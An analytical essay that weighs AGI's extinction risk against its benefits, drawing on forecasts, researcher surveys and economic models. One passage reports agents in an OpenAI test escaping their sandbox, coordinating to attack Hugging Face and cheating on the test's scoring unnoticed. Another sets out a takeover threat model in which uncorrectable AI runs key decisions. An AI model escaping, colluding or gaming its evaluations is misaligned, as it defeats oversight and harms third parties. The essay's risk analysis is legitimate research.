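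There is also evidence that settling space without AGI would be difficult. Ord thinks that keeping a spacecraft working for millions of years would take very impressive engineering, and that such journeys would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Greaves and MacAskill agree that digital beings would be much easier to sustain on the way. Nobody has built even a small version of any of these probes. Armstrong and Sandberg make it plausible that settlement without AGI breaks no physical law, but they don't show that people would manage it.

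AGI could matter more for whether the galaxy's inhabitants are digital or biological than for whether humanity can settle it. In the table, the Milky Way holds a billion times as many lives if its people are digital. A digital person with an ordinary human range of abilities would be a form of AGI, or something very close to it, so a permanent ban on AGI would probably rule out the whole digital column. Even if humanity were certain to settle the Milky Way without AGI, V0 would be a billionth of V1, and p* would be 99.9999999%.

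The argument from digital people supports Decker's side more strongly than the one about reaching other stars. It requires digital people to be conscious and about as well off as biological ones. Greaves and MacAskill think that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for conscious digital minds, but nobody knows whether such minds will ever exist. The argument counts only against never building AGI, because digital people could fill the galaxy just as well after a century of safety research.

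### Whether an earlier start adds anything

Bostrom's figure for λ depends on the assumption that the future has a fixed end, so starting a year late leaves one year less. If starting a year late also moved the end back a year, nothing would be lost. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Ord, Forethought, 2024) shows that the usual case for faster progress depends on the same assumption.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives the mathematics. Let v₀ be the value that humanity produces each year at present, and v₁ the value that it will produce each year at the very end of its history. Now suppose that all forms of progress move forward by a short time t. The change in the total value of the future is approximately

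- with a fixed end date: (v₁ − v₀) × t
- with an end date that moves forward too: −v₀ × t

If a year at today's level has value v₀ = 1 and a year at the final level has value v₁ = 1,000, advancing progress by a year gains 999 when the date of humanity's end is fixed, because humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity skips the same year but gets no extra year at the final level, so it loses 1.

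Neither formula includes the length of the future. If the future lasts a thousand times as long, with the same value per year at its end, avoiding extinction becomes about a thousand times more valuable, while an earlier start is worth no more than before. Bostrom's exchange rate therefore shifts towards safety as the future gets longer.

Ord's examples of fixed ends include the Sun burning out and an asteroid impact. An end that comes sooner if progress is faster might be a nuclear war, or a technology that inevitably destroys whoever discovers it. Forethought's essay takes no position on which kind of end is more likely. The estimates of λ from dying stars and receding galaxies assume a fixed end, since humans can't change when either process happens. If humanity's own inventions are more likely to end it, those estimates overstate how much is lost by waiting, and λ could be zero or slightly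 negative.

Ord allows that advancing progress could still be good even if it also made humanity's end come earlier, provided that humanity skipped the risk of extinction in the period it jumped over. For AGI, the background risk h already covers this benefit.

Building AGI a year sooner would also differ from moving all progress forward by a year, because it would advance one technology while safety research and the institutions that might govern AGI stayed roughly where they were. Ord treats such uneven change as a separate question. He suggests that if advancing all progress turned out to be harmful, it might be better to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technology.

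## Surveys, forecasts and records on the chance of extinction

Because the loss from delay λ is so small, a utilitarian's answer depends mainly on two probabilities, the launch risk p and the background risk h. Nobody has launched an AGI, so there is no record from which to calculate p. The estimates of it are judgements, mostly by AI researchers and experienced forecasters. The record for h goes back hundreds of thousands of years, but it covers only the oldest dangers.

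Few published figures match p exactly, because p assumes that somebody builds AGI and counts only extinction. Many people instead estimate the chance that AI will ever cause extinction, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds AGI. Many also count outcomes that humans would survive.

### Forecasts from 2026 and 2022

The most recent panel forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how quickly AI advanced up to 2030.

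| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for the rapid scenario are nearly conditional on somebody building AGI, so they match p better than most survey results do. They concern mass death rather than extinction, but anything that killed everyone within five years would also kill more than 10% of people, so an expert who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance can't consistently give extinction within five years a higher one.

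The true figure for extinction is probably well below that ceiling. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists estimated the chances of both catastrophe and extinction. The median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, a quarter as much. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10% estimate for catastrophe would imply about 2.5% for extinction. This conversion is rough because the two groups had different members and the 2022 forecasts did not assume rapid progress.

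The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so its question covered extinction alone. The specialists' median was near 3%, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives as the tournament's result, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. After the participants had debated the question with one another for months, the middle 90% of individual answers, even leaving out seven people who answered zero, still ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

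Some widely reported figures can't serve as estimates of p because they count outcomes much less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Victims of cybercrime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, so a few bad years of AI-assisted fraud might cross the financial threshold without killing anyone.

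### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

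*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) quotes the main question from the 2023 round, which is about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...". In 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. With three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

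This question differs from p in two ways. It isn't conditional on anyone building AGI, which makes the answers too low as estimates of p, and it includes disempowerment, which makes them too high. Suppose a researcher answers 10%, thinks AGI has an 80% chance of ever existing, and expects half of the bad outcomes to be extinction. If only AGI could cause such outcomes, that researcher's p is

10% × 0.5/0.8 = 6.25%

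If all the bad outcomes were extinction, p would be 12.5%. AI Impacts' question doesn't separate these two researchers. (Leaving disempowerment out of p does not make it harmless. It lowers V1 instead.)

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5%. The median doubled to 10% in a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so researchers did not necessarily become twice as worried. People tend to choose round numbers, and when few of them choose anything between 5% and 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

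The wording of the question also affects the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 round put four versions of the question to random groups of researchers. Three versions had a median of 5%. The fourth, which asked about the chance of such an outcome through humans' inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%. That is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome from all AI causes together, yet the group asked about it gave the higher figure.

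In the 2016 round, 352 researchers answered a question that did assume advanced AI, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that their median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run impact, with human extinction as the example, was 5%. The assumption of advanced AI makes the oldest survey the closest to p in one respect, although an extremely bad outcome need not be extinction.

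The results of all these surveys depend on who replies. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. We also don't know what the 90% who ignored the invitation think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) had a far more skewed sample, made up of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, and found a median of about 50% on a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question.

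Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, since they probably reflect training data that includes the surveys. They therefore shouldn't count as further evidence that 10% is right.

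### Figures from prominent researchers

Several researchers publicly gave their own estimates around September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. The table draws on *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

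| Researcher | Chance of human extinction from AI | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported |
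| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These statements are at least about extinction itself. None is explicitly conditional on AGI, though the people who give a short period must expect very powerful AI within it. The periods are easy to get wrong when repeating the statements. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes Anthropic's researchers as warning about "this decade", which has only a few years left, but the article itself quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade".

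Other warnings from the same weeks include no numerical estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Losing control of AI might lead to extinction, but it might also leave people alive with no say over their future.

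*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists earlier estimates of the probability of "doom" ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), but cautions that the people on its list don't all mean the same thing by the word.

A list of public statements is also a poor sample of informed opinion, because people who consider the risk negligible have less reason to announce a number. Nanda's and Irving's figures come from interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and describes the sample as unrepresentative.

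The sceptics mostly question how extinction would happen. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily get from designing a lethal virus to producing one, because each step must happen in the right order and under the right conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI that brought down the world's institutions would need another way to kill the survivors.

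These objections are good reasons to lower p and not to read "catastrophe" as "extinction", but they don't justify a p of zero. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter AI might trick a person into making and releasing the virus. The difficulties Xing describes might also be much less serious for a system better than any microbiologist, and by definition AGI would at least match one. Hinton endorsed 10% and then said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

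### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's summary of their investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test calculated its scores and to cheat on it. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know what was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

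This is direct evidence about control, which the surveys can't provide. It shows that current systems sometimes act well outside their assigned tasks, that they can coordinate while doing so, and that a leading developer may not notice. Neither AI Impacts' survey nor the 2026 panel reflects this evidence, because both collected their answers before July.

The incident raises p only if it was more likely in a world where AGI would kill everyone than in one where it wouldn't. Someone who starts with a p of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. If they think the incident was twice as likely in the fatal world, the odds become 2 to 9 and p rises to 18%. If they think it was five times as likely, p rises to 36%. If they think clumsy testing would produce such incidents equally often in both worlds, p stays at 10%.

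Nobody can measure that ratio without a set of past launches, some fatal and some harmless. The July attack could even be a reason to lower p. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected frightening events to lead to protective rules before AI killed a tenth of humanity, and the attack might be such an event. It is too early to tell whether people will act on it as a warning or whether it is evidence that they won't.

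### The record of survival and the background risk

The length of time humanity has survived is evidence about the chance of extinction from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were μ, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − μ)^200,000. If μ were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were one in 87,000, the chance of surviving would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably below one in 87,000. The genus *Homo* has existed for roughly two million years, and using that figure instead lowers the second bound to one in 870,000.

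Humanity's record of survival may be biased evidence, because nobody would be around to look back on extinction. The three authors think this bias is unlikely to affect their bounds much. The bounds are consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of earlier human species, most of which died out.

The same reasoning puts only a very weak limit on the risk from newer dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If nuclear war had a 2.8% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would still have had a 10% chance of surviving this long. The standard that limits natural risk to one in 87,000 a year therefore allows a nuclear risk more than 2,000 times as high. Engineered pandemics have an even shorter record, and AGI has none. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival without these technologies are not evidence of whether it would survive them.

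For human-made dangers, h depends on judgement, as p does. The 2022 tournament produced median forecasts of the chance of extinction by 2100 from the main causes.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes together | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. They put the chance of one that killed a tenth of humanity at 4% and 8%, many times their figures for extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, rather than extinction alone, over a hundred years at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war.

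Subtracting the AI row from the last row leaves a risk from all other causes of about 0.6% for the superforecasters and 3% for the specialists. Over 78 years, that is about 0.008% and 0.04% a year. The first figure is just below the range of 0.01% to 0.1% in the earlier examples, and the second is within it. These are only rough estimates of h, because medians of separate questions can't strictly be subtracted.

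The 2026 panel's forecasts suggest an upper limit for h. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes. Even if every catastrophe from those other causes killed everybody, h would be about 0.07% a year.

Some panel members thought AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. This makes it harder for a utilitarian to divide the risk between p and h. If terrorists used an AI system short of AGI to design a plague, the danger would belong in h, because humanity would face it even if it never launched AGI. Counting all AI-related risk in p makes building AGI look worse than it is and the alternative look safer than it is.

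### Which verdicts the evidence changes

The break-even risk p* was close to 100% if people would never leave Earth without AGI, and 10% if they had a 90% chance of settling the galaxy anyway. The next table compares the value of building with the value of never building in both cases, as shares of V1. The low value of p is the superforecasters' 0.38%, rounded up. The middle value is the latest median among AI researchers, and the high value is Irving's.

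| Launch risk p | Earth-bound without AGI (p* near 100%) | 90% chance of the galaxy without AGI (p* of 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Build: 0.996 against 0.000001 | Build: 0.996 against 0.9 |
| 10% | Build: 0.9 against 0.000001 | Tie: 0.9 against 0.9 |
| 50% | Build: 0.5 against 0.000001 | Never build: 0.5 against 0.9 |

In the Earth-bound case, a survey estimate of extinction risk would favour never building AGI only if it were almost exactly 100%. Even at Yampolskiy's 99.9%, building would have a thousand times the expected value of never building. A utilitarian who assumes that humanity would stay on Earth without AGI therefore has no use for evidence about launch risk when choosing between the two, which is a good reason to examine that assumption very carefully before relying on it.

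In the second case the decision depends on the evidence, and the middle value is exactly the break-even point. The adjustments for disempowerment and for the chance that nobody builds AGI are then enough to change the decision. Although both researchers gave AI Impacts the same answer, the one with a p of 6.25% should build and the one with a p of 12.5% should not.

The choice between the mean and the median survey answer also matters. The expected value of building falls in direct proportion to p, so a utilitarian who thinks p is equally likely to be 0% or 20% should act as if it were 10%. Someone who trusts every researcher in a survey equally should therefore use the mean. Taken at face value, the 2023 median of 5% favours building, while the 2023 mean of 16.2% favours never building. A few very high answers, some of which may be careless, raise the mean, but the median is effectively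 unaffected by how high they are. A utilitarian needs some reason to think those researchers are wrong before ignoring their answers.

The value of p* in the second case depends on h, and people who are relaxed about one danger are often relaxed about the other, so it makes sense to take h and p from the same group. If settling the galaxy without AGI took a thousand years and h stayed constant, p* would be about 8% using the superforecasters' h and about 32% using the specialists'. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are far lower, at 0.38% and 3%. Both groups' figures therefore favour building AGI over never building it, even for someone who thinks humanity could settle the galaxy without it. This would still hold for the superforecasters if they gave AGI only a 10% chance of existing by 2100, which would raise their p to 3.8%.

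However, their figures are from 2022, and a thousand years is a guess. Using Irving's 50% would change the conclusion for almost any plausible h. For p* to reach 50%, background risk would have to be about 0.07% a year for the whole thousand years, which is the upper limit from the 2026 panel, assuming every catastrophe kills everyone. If settlement took only 300 years, even that risk would give a p* of about 19%.

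None of this favours building immediately over waiting. To make up for the danger of the wait, ten years of safety research would have to cut the launch risk by about a fifth on the superforecasters' figures, or about an eighth on the specialists'.

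## Economic models that weigh growth and longer lives against extinction

Economists calculate V1 and V0 from consumption, lifespan and population size, rather than from the chance of settling the galaxy. The best-known calculation of this kind is by Charles Jones of Stanford. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; final version 2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

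He imagines a social planner, a single decision-maker who maximises everyone's combined welfare. The planner is close to a total utilitarian but gives less weight to well-being the later it comes, and this difference matters a great deal.

### Running AI until the danger outweighs the growth

In the first model, the planner can run an advanced AI for any number of years and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g and humanity faces a yearly risk δ of extinction. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever.

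Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, a ratio he calls v. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. An average American consumes $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

One more year of AI costs each person a probability δ of losing all their later years, each of which is worth v years of consumption. It also raises their consumption in all those years by a proportion g. The planner should keep going until the cost equals the gain:

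δ × v = g, or v = g/δ

The size of the population, N, drops out here too, because doubling it doubles both sides.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. In the first year, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, v rises, because each extra dollar means less to them while being alive means at least as much. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

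How long that takes depends on how well-being rises with consumption. If it rises with the logarithm of consumption, every doubling adds the same amount of well-being. Raising v from 6 to 10 then requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The planner accepts a 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, chance of extinction over those 40 years.

If δ is 2% instead, the loss in the first year is 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is still only 10%, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

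### Why wealth adds less and less

Most economists assume that well-being levels off faster than the logarithm. They measure the rate with a number, γ (gamma), which is 1 for the logarithm and higher for curves that level off faster. The table gives the planner's choice for three values of γ, with g at 10% and δ at 1%.

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of running AI | Chance of extinction |
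|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ at 2, a person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is their consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Someone at the average gets 6. Doubling their consumption raises this to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. So no amount of extra consumption can make a year of their life more than a sixth better than it is now, whereas extinction would take away the whole 6. In slides from August 2025, Jones remarks that people need more years to enjoy the living standards they already have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

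Poorer people have more to gain from growth. On the same curve, someone who consumes half the American average gets a utility of 5 from a year of life, and values that year at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would want the AI switched on even with δ at 2%, although the average American would not. Most people in the world consume less than the average American, so a utilitarian who counts everyone should accept more risk than a v of 6 implies, provided that the growth reaches the poor.

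### A single gamble

The second model is closer to the choice between building AGI and never building it. The planner either adopts AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Write U₀ for total welfare without AI and U₁ for total welfare with AI if humanity survives. The highest acceptable risk is the break-even risk again, with these totals in place of V0 and V1:

p* = 1 − U₀/U₁

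What Jones adds is a way to work out the two totals. He assumes that the planner discounts later well-being at a yearly rate ρ, that births add a proportion b to the population each year, and that deaths remove a proportion m. These combine into a single effective discount rate,

r = ρ − b + m

because a growing population offsets the planner's impatience. With γ at 2, total welfare per person now alive is

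U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The first term is the welfare of people who have everything they could want, and the second subtracts what they lose by not being that rich yet. In the main example r is 2%, and consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Then

- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

and p* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, r falls to 1.5% and welfare with AI rises to 458. p* is then 29%. The next table gives the cutoffs for all three curves, including an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite at once.

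| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or lower, infinite consumption means infinite well-being, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ. With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than 10% growth, but halving the death rate raises the cutoff by a factor of roughly 6 to 14.

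Tom Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, explains why the cutoffs with longer lives stay above 25%. Suppose consumption didn't matter and people discounted their own futures at 1% a year. A life with a 1% yearly death rate would then be worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, and a life with a 0.5% death rate would be worth 1/0.015, or about 67. Giving up a quarter of 67 leaves about 50, so the longer life alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction.

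If Jones's model leaves out longer lives and γ is 2, the 3% chance of extinction that AI specialists gave in 2022 is below the cutoff, but the AI researchers' latest median of 10% is above it. With γ at 3, only the superforecasters' 0.38% is low enough. Estimates of γ from people's ordinary choices are often around 1.5. Jones doesn't tabulate that value, but his formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for it, almost exactly the researchers' median.

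### Why patience reverses the answer

A total utilitarian should be uneasy about an r of 2%, which gives the first hundred years about 86% of the total weight and everything after the first thousand years about two billionths. Utilitarians count a person's well-being equally whenever that person lives. Their only reason to discount future well-being is the chance that humanity will have gone extinct, and even the higher estimates of background risk were well below 0.1% a year.

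Jones therefore tries a much lower discount rate, with ρ − b at −0.45% instead of 1%. These are the results with γ at 2 and infinite consumption:

| | Ordinary discounting | Less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Deaths halved | 30% | 91% |

If AGI doesn't lengthen lives, a patient planner is more cautious than an impatient one, because the patient planner gives more weight to the future that extinction would destroy. But the same patient planner would accept a 91% chance of killing everyone if AGI did lengthen lives.

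The longer lives matter so much because they increase the population. Suppose births and deaths are both 1% a year, so the population stays level. If AI halves the death rate and the birth rate stays the same, the population grows by 0.5% a year forever, and after a thousand years it is about 150 times as large as it would have been without AI. An impatient planner gives these additional people very little weight, but they are nearly all that matters to a patient one.

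If births fell by half a percentage point along with deaths, r would not change, and every cutoff in the columns with halved deaths would return to its value without the halving. For instance, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, p* would be 4.9% instead of 29%.

A blog post, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, isolates the effect by letting AI change population growth directly. When AI raises that growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff rises from 30% in the original model to 52%. The post then drops total utilitarianism's assumption that every additional happy person adds the same amount to welfare. If each extra person instead adds less than the last, the cutoff falls to 36% using the logarithm of the population, and to 8% using a more sharply curved function.

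Jones anticipates the worry about permanent population growth and gives an example without such growth. In it, a fixed number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and the planner doesn't discount the future. With 100 million births a year, the population settles at ten billion if people live 100 years, and at twenty billion if AI doubles lifespans to 200 years. The longer lives double total welfare, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

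The example shows that the population doesn't have to grow forever, but it still has to double. A utilitarian who accepted the 50% risk would do so for the sake of having ten billion more people alive at any one time.

### The same population in both worlds

Now suppose that the world has room for only ten billion people, with or without AGI. If lifespans double from 100 to 200 years, only 50 million people can be born each year instead of 100 million. The population is still ten billion, so if each year of life is as good as before, total welfare is unchanged and p* is zero, apart from any gain in consumption. On the total view, one life of 200 years is worth the same as two lives of 100 years at the same yearly level of well-being.

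Longer lives could still make each year better, for example by reducing illness and grief. If they made every year 10% better for ever, p* would be 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, which is far below 91%.

The gain in consumption also counts for less and less as discounting disappears. With a constant population, r is just ρ. For γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the formula for p* reduces to

p* = (1/7) × ρ/(ρ + 0.02)

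| Discount rate ρ | p* |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 0 | 0 |

The cutoff falls towards zero because people without AGI also get richer. At 2% growth a year, they come very close to the maximum of 7 within a few centuries and then stay there. AGI would get them there sooner, and the total gain over all of history equals about seven more years at the maximum. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most about seven in a million to get AGI. In Ord's analysis of faster progress too, a longer future increases the loss from extinction but not the gain from arriving early.

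Jones notes that his planner is indifferent between a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population. In his model, the survivors never make up the lost numbers, because births are a fixed proportion of whoever is left. With a population cap, they could also return to ten billion in a few generations, so the loss of a tenth of humanity would be temporary, unlike extinction.

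AGI might raise the cap on population. In a little over 4,000 years, a population of eight billion growing by 0.5% a year would exceed even the estimate of what the Solar System could support, so the room for growth depends on the physical limits and on whether AGI lets people get closer to them. If AGI permanently doubled the number of people the world could hold, p* would be at least 50%. If people could achieve the same doubling later without AGI, nearly all of that advantage would disappear once the planner stopped discounting.

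AGI might also raise the maximum well-being a person can get from a year of life. Houlden mentions the economist Phil Trammell's suggestion that this maximum should rise as people invent new products, since someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines that nobody could buy a thousand years ago. If AGI raised the maximum from 7 to 14 and nothing else ever could, p* would again be about 50%, even without discounting. It is hard to know what would provide the extra well-being. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that models like these leave much of what makes a good life after AGI unspecified, because they measure it only by consumption, total utility or survival.

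### Growth without AI

The first model is further biased towards running AI because consumption stops growing permanently once the planner switches AI off. Houlden instead lets the economy grow by 2% a year when AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years in which AI runs. With a utility curve close to logarithmic, the planner in the original model would run AI for 37 years. In one of Houlden's cases this falls to 15 years, which cuts the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. In another, the planner never turns AI on. The change makes less difference when AI brings very fast growth, because people are so rich by the time the planner switches it off that a further 2% a year adds little to their well-being.

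Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause improves welfare only if well-being levels off slowly and either the planner is patient or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best it adds 3.27% to the discounted value of the future, and where it lowers welfare, the loss is around 0.4%.

He also lets the planner choose the length of the pause. His original table gave zero as the best length in many cases, but in August 2025 he reported an error in his code. It had selected pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones without checking very different lengths. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table had missed, so the original zeros are not reliable evidence against waiting. Discounting also counts against any pause in this model, since it treats later growth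 as worth less. Models of the best time to launch deal with the timing problem more fully.

### A much lower tolerance for risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a similar method but reaches a far more cautious answer. Its April 2026 revision makes it the most recent full model of this trade-off. The paper covers transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

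They divide the path to extinction into four steps:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives
- p₂: it takes over the main decisions from humans
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong

The total risk is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄. If each step has a 50% chance, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. On this view, pursuing the fastest growth also exposes humanity to the last two dangers.

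In the main case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts at 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner then tolerates an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. This limit rises to 45% under logarithmic well-being and falls to about 0.001% when γ is 2.

Most of the gap between these results and the cutoffs in "The A.I. Dilemma" comes from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero when someone has just enough to survive. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. On their curve, that person already has 99.5% of the highest possible well-being, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for the average American, compared with $250,000 in "The A.I. Dilemma".

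Replacing that figure with Jones's value of six years' consumption, while keeping the rest of their main case the same, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. A utilitarian therefore shouldn't use the 0.28% as evidence that economics rules out all but the tiniest risks. The 16% isn't a good guide either, since it still relies on 3% discounting and a constant difference in growth rates.

Because of discounting, the planner in the main case would also accept certain human extinction, as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At 3% a year, everything after 196 years carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. With logarithmic well-being, the planner would accept certain extinction after only 42 years. No total utilitarian who expected a long future could accept either outcome. Growiec and Prettner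 note that, with no discounting, a future in which humans never die out is infinitely valuable and any finite future is worse.

Their model also leaves out the effect that produced the 91%. They can include population growth by lowering the discount rate, but only if the population grows at the same rate with and without AI. They add that AI might lower background risk, which would favour the gamble, or raise it by helping people design pathogens.

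### Where the inputs come from

The cutoffs above look precise because the formulas are exact. The table shows how much evidence there is for the main numbers in "The A.I. Dilemma".

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk while AI runs | 1% or 2% | Invented for illustration |
| Growth with AI | 10% a year, or infinite consumption | Assumed, to give AI the benefit of the doubt |
| Deaths with AI | Halved | Assumed |
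| Growth without AI | 2% a year | The American average over the past 150 years |
| Value of a year of life | Six years' consumption | Values that American policymakers use |
| Curvature γ | 1 to 3 | Economists' estimates, mostly above 1 |
| Discount rate less births | 1%, or −0.45% | Chosen for the example |

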